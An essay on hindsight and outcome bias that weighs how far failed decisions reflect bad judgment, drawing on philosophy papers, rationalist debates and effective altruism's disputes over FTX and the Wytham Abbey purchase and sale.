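Hedden, a philosopher, argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that an outcome is often evidence about what the decision maker knew, as Baron and Hershey had allowed, and also about what that knowledge supported. He imagines an analyst who has all the data on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember which of two versions of a statistical formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other gives 0.1%. If an exposed person then gets cancer, the analyst should become almost certain that the first version is correct, and so that the data supported the 99.9% estimate all along.

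People who say their failed prediction was reasonable at the time may be correct, but Bronfman argues in *Rationality in Hindsight* that the failure is some evidence that it wasn't. Evidence can mislead and still be evidence. A fair coin can land heads ten times in a row, but ten heads are still evidence that the coin has two heads. Bronfman doesn't measure how strong the evidence from a failed prediction is, and for a close call it may be as weak as the evidence Trump's victory gave in Polymarket's favor.

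None of this justifies the people who marked down a gambler for losing on a fair roulette wheel. Kevin Dorst argues in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (2024) that if people trust their own judgment but are unsure how likely they had thought an event was, learning that it happened should raise their estimate of how strongly they had expected it. When they know the odds exactly, as with a fair coin, it should not. MacIver's contrast between poker and life is therefore right, because the less certain the odds were, the more a result can show about the person who estimated them.

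MacIver also has a practical reason for blaming people in hindsight. Near his parents' home, a side road that almost nobody uses joins the main road just after a blind bend. Drivers can take the bend comfortably at 60 miles per hour, but the posted speed is 25. Any one driver who ignores the signs is very unlikely to cause a crash. But if the risk is one in a million per trip and a thousand cars a day take the bend too fast, there will be a crash about every three years. MacIver would treat the driver who crashes as someone who should have seen it coming, so that the others slow down, and he accepts that this is probably unfair to that driver. His argument is about incentives, so it doesn't depend on the unlucky driver having reasoned worse than the rest. A speed camera would be fairer, since it catches bad decisions whatever their outcome, but few decisions can be monitored that way.

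### Losing again and again

Yudkowsky's slogan that rationalists should win seems to contradict Alexander's advice. Yudkowsky explained in 2009 that the slogan came from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A being that has predicted people's choices correctly 99 times out of 100 offers a player two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Many philosophers would take both, because the contents are already fixed and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the second alone. But at that accuracy, people who take both average $11,000, compared with $990,000 for people who take only the second. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to call taking both rational.

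He argued more broadly that people who console themselves with how reasonable they were "as loss after loss piles up" should reconsider what they call rational if supposedly irrational people keep predictably beating them. When a reader objected that rational agents maximise expected performance, which may differ from actual performance, someone warned in reply that people use this argument to defend ruined plans. Another commenter suggested that when a trading company fails, the gap between its expected and actual results is a reason to doubt its expectations.

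Yudkowsky objects to repeated, predictable losses, which is compatible with changing your mind only a little after one loss. In the careful-team example, three failures are enough to reverse a favourable opinion. Most people get less clear evidence from their own lives. Raymond Arnold, in *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* (2023), says that asking "am I winning, generally?" gives slow and noisy feedback, because so much else affects the answer. He thinks rationality is most useful where information is scarce and common wisdom is inadequate, such as early in the coronavirus pandemic. People in those situations also have few comparable results to learn from.

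In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that good results alone cannot show which way of deciding is best. A record helps only if whatever produced the past successes is still at work in the new problem. Trusting your gut, for example, may work well for judging people but badly for picking stocks. Deciding whether a record carries over requires beliefs about why the method worked, and defending those beliefs by their past success raises the same question again. At some point, they argue, people have to rely on principles they accept for other reasons, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

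The difficulty is greatest for people trying to improve the far future, who never observe the results they care about. Some mistakes would also be permanent, so mathematical proofs that a method does well after unlimited attempts offer little reassurance. Clifton and DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, point out that nobody has a set of past catastrophes from advanced AI to learn from.

One commenter replied that people accept principles like Occam's razor only because they have worked, and would drop them if they stopped working. But the past record fits a rule that stops working today just as well as one that keeps working. Preferring the rule that keeps working already assumes that simpler explanations are better, as Yudkowsky noted in 2007.

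## Disputes over using the distinction to excuse failures

Effective altruists have had to apply the process norm to two failures of their own: the movement's reliance on FTX, and Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that an EA charity bought as a conference centre and sold at a loss of about £9 million. People in both disputes rarely used Duke's word "resulting", but they were arguing about it when they wrote about hindsight bias, expected value and what looked wise in retrospect.

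### What effective altruists could have known about FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after apparently using customers' money to cover losses at Alameda Research, a hedge fund that Bankman-Fried had also founded. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, was less than a year old and already one of the largest funders in effective altruism. The fund's staff resigned, and charities lost grants they were counting on.

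Supporters of the movement defended the decision to trust Bankman-Fried, rely on his money and hold him up as a model donor, but they did not excuse the fraud. *My reaction to FTX*, a thread reposted on the EA Forum after the resignations, called making risky trades with depositors' funds without telling them "grossly immoral".

They argued that the warning signs people listed afterwards were weak. FTX was a cryptocurrency company with young founders, enormous reported profits and a base in the Bahamas, but plenty of honest companies fit much of that description. People with more expertise had missed the fraud too. Outside investors had put in about $2 billion, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia. Some FTX employees kept much of their life savings on the exchange. In early 2022, about 40 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that FTX would default on customer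 funds that year.

One EA Forum writer accepted much of this but thought it excused the movement too easily. Sequoia makes many risky investments and can do well even if half of them fail. The Future Fund was a far larger share of EA's funding than FTX was of any investor's portfolio. Effective altruists had also lent Bankman-Fried credibility. 80,000 Hours had featured him on its homepage, and he had served on the board of the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations.

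Critics added that effective altruists had information that investors may have lacked. Many of Alameda's staff walked out in 2018, and some people say they warned EA leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct at the time. Other facts were public. One forum list included a recording, available since 2013, in which the man who later became FTX's chief compliance officer discussed how to hide the source of cheating at an online poker site.

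Anyone who lists warning signs after a collapse will pick the ones that turned out to matter. One commenter called it hindsight bias to say that someone should have investigated FTX in particular, because beforehand it was one of many things that might have gone wrong. A fair test would check every major donor for the same signs and count how many honest donors showed them, but nobody in the dispute produced that count.

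Another commenter distinguished predicting the collapse from preparing for it. Having more to lose did not help effective altruists foresee the fraud, but people wear seat belts without predicting a crash. The movement could have worked out beforehand what would happen to grant recipients if FTX went bankrupt. This criticism relies much less on hindsight, since a three-year-old cryptocurrency company could easily have run out of money without fraud. The objection was that a legal opinion on a major donor's insolvency would have been embarrassing if it leaked, and that donors who feel distrusted may take their money elsewhere.

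The money at stake would have justified some effort to investigate. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2024), wrote that the organization, then the movement's largest funder, had expected the Future Fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. A 1% chance of losing even $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million. Investigators might have stopped charities from making plans that depended on Future Fund grants, though they could not have saved money that belonged to FTX's customers.

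Some forum users thought the mistake was that few effective altruists had treated misconduct at FTX as a question worth discussing, so few had estimated its probability. This weakens the defence that their process was sound, because anyone who never considered the risk but says they would have rated it low is defending a judgment they did not make.

James Fodor, also writing on the EA Forum, argued that the collapse was part of a longer pattern of weak governance in EA organisations. His criticism applies even if no one suspected fraud, because an outsider can ask whether a company has a functioning board and rules on conflicts of interest without knowing what its managers are hiding. It also rests on several cases, so it is less open to the charge of judging by one bad result.

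The dispute then turned to who had taken responsibility. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote soon after the collapse that he would be ashamed if goodwill he had helped create had "laundered fraud". He also said he had probably been wrong to think people were unlikely to misuse EA ideas to cause harm. In a later exchange on LessWrong, one participant thought EA had examined itself more thoroughly than most movements would have. Another asked who had lost their job, who had admitted a major fault and what had changed, and dismissed most of the discussion as bickering. A third said that, as they understood it, MacAskill had drafted fuller reflections but his charity's board had asked him to hold them back because of the legal risk. Withholding them may have been prudent, but it left outsiders with less of the reasoning they would need to accept a process defence.

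### Cowen's argument and the parody

The Future Fund paid for work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential. In Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen observed that hardly anyone associated with the fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. He therefore doubted that they could predict such risks in far more complex and distant systems. He would rather invest in talent and good institutions than in refining the predictions.

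Scott Alexander answered with a parody that imagined the media covering other subjects the way they cover effective altruism. In one example, a leading climatologist is wounded in a mass shooting. Journalists ask why anyone should trust climatologists when his models can supposedly predict the Earth's temperature until 2200, but he couldn't predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood.

Alexander argued that Cowen used "existential risk" in two senses, and that estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic has little in common with auditing a cryptocurrency exchange. Critics replied that the climatologist in the comparison was one man, whereas EA was a movement with people responsible for protecting it. One suggested that a closer comparison would be a climate organisation that builds its headquarters on a flood plain and buys no insurance. After a flood, people could reasonably think less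 of its judgment about climate risks.

Another forum user proposed weighing past failures by their relevance to the claim being judged. In the user's example, a stranger predicts a pandemic of "pigeon flu". A record of bad pandemic forecasts would count heavily against the prediction, elementary errors in a statistics paper would count somewhat, and being terrible at video games would hardly count at all. The user thought that missing the danger at FTX was most like the statistical errors, which are embarrassing and bear on general competence but are weak evidence about pandemic predictions.

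A single failure supports only a small update. Suppose 95% of people who are good at forecasting existential risks would have missed the fraud, and 99% of people who are bad at it. Someone who was 80% confident that the Future Fund's forecasters were good at it should then drop to about 79%. These percentages are invented, but so many investors and journalists missed the fraud that the first two cannot be far apart. Cowen has a better case on institutions, because the fund's staff had more reason than most to ask where their money came from and what would happen if it stopped.

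### Wytham Abbey

Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, bought Wytham Abbey in April 2022 for just under £15 million. The money came from Open Philanthropy and had no connection with FTX. News of the purchase spread soon after FTX collapsed, and critics mocked the building as a castle. In early 2024 Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell the abbey, and it went on the market that May at its purchase price.

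Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) confirms that the charity completed the sale in November 2025. The accounts give the price as £6 million and record an impairment loss of £8,593,798, a write-down of the building's value. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) puts the price at £5.95 million, so the £6 million figure is probably rounded. The press reported the sale in February, and a later forum post mistakenly gave that as the date of the sale.

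The project's founder had explained the purchase on the EA Forum after the criticism began. He had been to very productive workshops at specialist centres such as Oberwolfach, a mathematics institute in Germany, where researchers could think about ideas instead of logistics. He wanted something similar near Oxford. The team visited the three properties it could find with at least 20 bedrooms within about 50 minutes of the city. Wytham was larger and closer than the other two, and had several rooms that could hold more than 40 people. The others cost around £6 million and £9 million, but needed millions of pounds of work and would probably have delayed the project by years.

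The founder said that, by the team's calculations, the abbey would be anywhere from moderately cheaper to slightly more expensive than renting venues, depending on how much people used it. His main argument was that it would make many more valuable workshops possible. He also thought the experiment cost less than it appeared, because the charity would still own the building.

Other defenders took up that last point and treated the purchase as an investment. One predicted that the charity would lose $1 million to $3 million on resale. Another expected it to recover at least half its money even in the worst market. It recovered about 40%, a loss of roughly $12 million. Critics had said at the time that few people buy country houses, that old buildings are expensive to maintain, and that £15 million in the stock market might earn about £1 million a year. One bad sale does not prove that every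 estimate behind the purchase was careless, but the result fell well outside the range each defender had given. It should therefore reduce confidence that the money was safe more than confidence that the workshops were worthwhile.

### What the funder concluded

Berger separated two criticisms of the grant. FTX's collapse left less money for the work the abbey was meant to support, so Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants, and this one no longer met it. Berger did not think that was a big problem in itself. He argued that if all of a funder's grants still look good after its expected funding falls by half, the funder was not spending aggressively enough before. He still thought he had made a mistake by not objecting. He had considered the risk to Open Philanthropy but missed the harm that an "effective altruist castle" would do to people who had nothing to do with the decision.

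Berger's first argument is a fair use of the process norm, but it would defend almost any failed grant unless the funder can show why this one had looked good. His admission about reputation is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because at least one person involved had noticed the risk beforehand. The founder said he had felt "a little nervous" about how the purchase would look.

The Open Philanthropy employee who reviewed the project later wrote on the forum that the analysis had found the abbey's running costs clearly above what the funder would now pay for its events, though comfortably acceptable under the old standard. Publicity was among the ten most important considerations but not the top three. The reviewer called the outcome a tragic story, in which a well-run project no longer met the funding standard because of events beyond anyone's control.

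That verdict partly depends on the FTX dispute. Berger says the old standard was lower because FTX's enormous commitments had made money seem abundant. If it was reasonable to count on those commitments, buying the abbey was a reasonable decision that turned out badly. But if effective altruists should have been more doubtful about FTX, some of the same criticism applies to the purchase.

The founder thought closing the project might itself be the mistake. His best guess was that continuing would have looked unwise by 2026 but quite wise by the early 2030s. He accepted that he could easily be wrong, and nobody can test the forecast now that the project has closed.

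After the sale, a forum user argued that the charity had lost so much because it was in a hurry to escape bad publicity, and would have done better to wait. Another replied that 18 months on the market is not obviously hurried, and that waiting also has costs. The first user then qualified the claim. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) says it cut the price on the advice of property experts because demand had weakened since 2022. The charity was also winding down, and said it did not want to speculate on future prices. A later rise in country house prices would not show that selling when it did was a bad decision, and the low sale price does not by itself show that the purchase was a mistake.

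### What an outsider can check

Judging the purchase ex ante would require the calculations the team made at the time. The founder's explanation gave their conclusion but did not include a forecast of how many events the abbey would host, the cost per event or an estimate of its resale value. One critic observed that he could have written almost the same thing about a building that cost £1.5 million or £150 million. The later review described its reasoning in detail but also left out the figures.

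One defender, who had visited another of the candidate venues, thought it unreasonable to demand even semi-formal estimates of impact. He argued that in late 2021 donors had committed billions of dollars to reducing existential risk and fewer than a thousand people were working on it, so a quick calculation was enough to show that spending money to save those people's time made sense. This argument supports buying some venue, but it doesn't show that Wytham was worth £6 million to £9 million more than the alternatives, not counting the alternatives' repair costs.

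After the closure, another forum user estimated how many retreats the abbey would have needed to host to pay for itself. The user guessed that ownership would cost 5% of the building's value a year, or about 750,000, and that housing 25 people in Oxford for four nights would cost about 20,000. The user was careless about pounds and dollars, but these figures imply about 38 such retreats a year, counting only savings on accommodation. Savings on meeting rooms and staff time would lower that number. If someone had written even this crude an estimate in 2022, critics and defenders could have compared it with the bookings.

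Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures agreed in advance that the charity would sell the abbey if it proved not cost-effective enough, and they kept to that agreement. The agreement is good evidence that they had planned for failure, but it does not show how likely they thought failure was.

### Why forgiving losses can reward bad bets

Defending a failed decision by pointing to the process behind it can create bad incentives, even when the defence is sincere. In a discussion of FTX, an EA Forum user pointed out that a community risks encouraging too many gambles if it heaps praise on people whose gambles succeed but judges failed gambles only by their expected value.

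Suppose a bet is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 12. Its expected value is −1 (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12), so it is a bad bet. But whether it appeals to the person making it depends on how other people assign credit.

| How others assign credit | After a win | After a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By result | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| By expected value | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wins by result, losses forgiven | +10 | 0 | +5 |

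Either standard, applied consistently, gives the bettor the right incentive on average. Mixing them gives the bettor an expected 5 points of credit for a bad bet, however large the possible loss. Even if the loss is only partly forgiven, the bet remains attractive unless the bettor bears at least five-sixths of the blame for it.

Effective altruists had praised Bankman-Fried's success in a similar way. One forum user admitted to having a "What Would SBF Do?" sticker by the bed, which an attendee had made for a 2022 EA conference. Probably few admirers had worked out whether his fortune came from good decisions before they treated him as an example.

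The user who had warned about praising successful gamblers accepted that judging everyone by expected value could fix the incentives, but thought it impractical because someone would have to identify all of a person's decisions and estimate the value of each. Praise and blame based on results at least bear some relation to the quality of the bets, though unlucky people receive blame they don't deserve.

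Judging by results can also make people too cautious. If the bet in the example instead gains 12 or loses 10, its expected value is +1. But if critics blame losses twice as heavily as they praise wins, the person making the bet expects 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 20, or −4, and turns down a good bet. Duke and Galef discussed this kind of defensive decision-making. Berger worries about it too, and wants Open Philanthropy to remain able to make big bets that may fail embarrassingly. After Wytham Abbey, though, he wanted a higher standard for grants that could look extravagant and damage the wider community. The expected value should include other people's losses from the start, even if the person making the bet will never bear them.

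### Telling an explanation from an excuse

The most useful evidence that a failed decision was made well is a forecast written before the outcome, including the main assumptions and the conditions for stopping. For a conference centre, that could mean expected bookings, running costs and a range for the resale price. Such a forecast can still be careless, but its author cannot adjust it after the failure. Where insiders have no reason to write down an unwelcome forecast, outsiders might. One forum user proposed permanent prediction markets on scandals, with anonymous trading. Another objected that a corrupt billionaire could bet on his own innocence. The reply was that his bets would increase the reward for anyone who investigated him and bet against him.

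People should also apply the same standard to their successes. If Effective Ventures had sold the abbey for £20 million, its defenders would have had to attribute part of the profit to the property market, just as they attribute part of the loss to it. This extends Galef's selective skeptic test from a single explanation to a whole record. A funder who reviews only failures will find plenty of bad luck. Also reviewing a random sample of successes would show how many were bad bets that happened to pay off.

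Outside reviewers are less likely to protect the people who made a decision. Open Philanthropy's review of Wytham was careful, according to its author, but the funder was examining a project it had paid for. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, was more independent when it investigated Effective Ventures after FTX's bankruptcy. Civil Society reported that the Commission found weaknesses in the charity's governance and said the trustees had tried to correct them at the earliest opportunity. The inquiry examined how the trustees ran the charity, a narrower question than whether effective altruists should have trusted Bankman-Fried.

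Reviewers can also show outcome bias, so they should see only the information available at the time and grade the decision before learning the result. That is difficult with a famous failure because reviewers already know the result, but a funder could mix older, less familiar grants into the same review and remove the names. A review of Wytham Abbey would start with the costings that the founder mentioned in 2022, if Effective Ventures published them.
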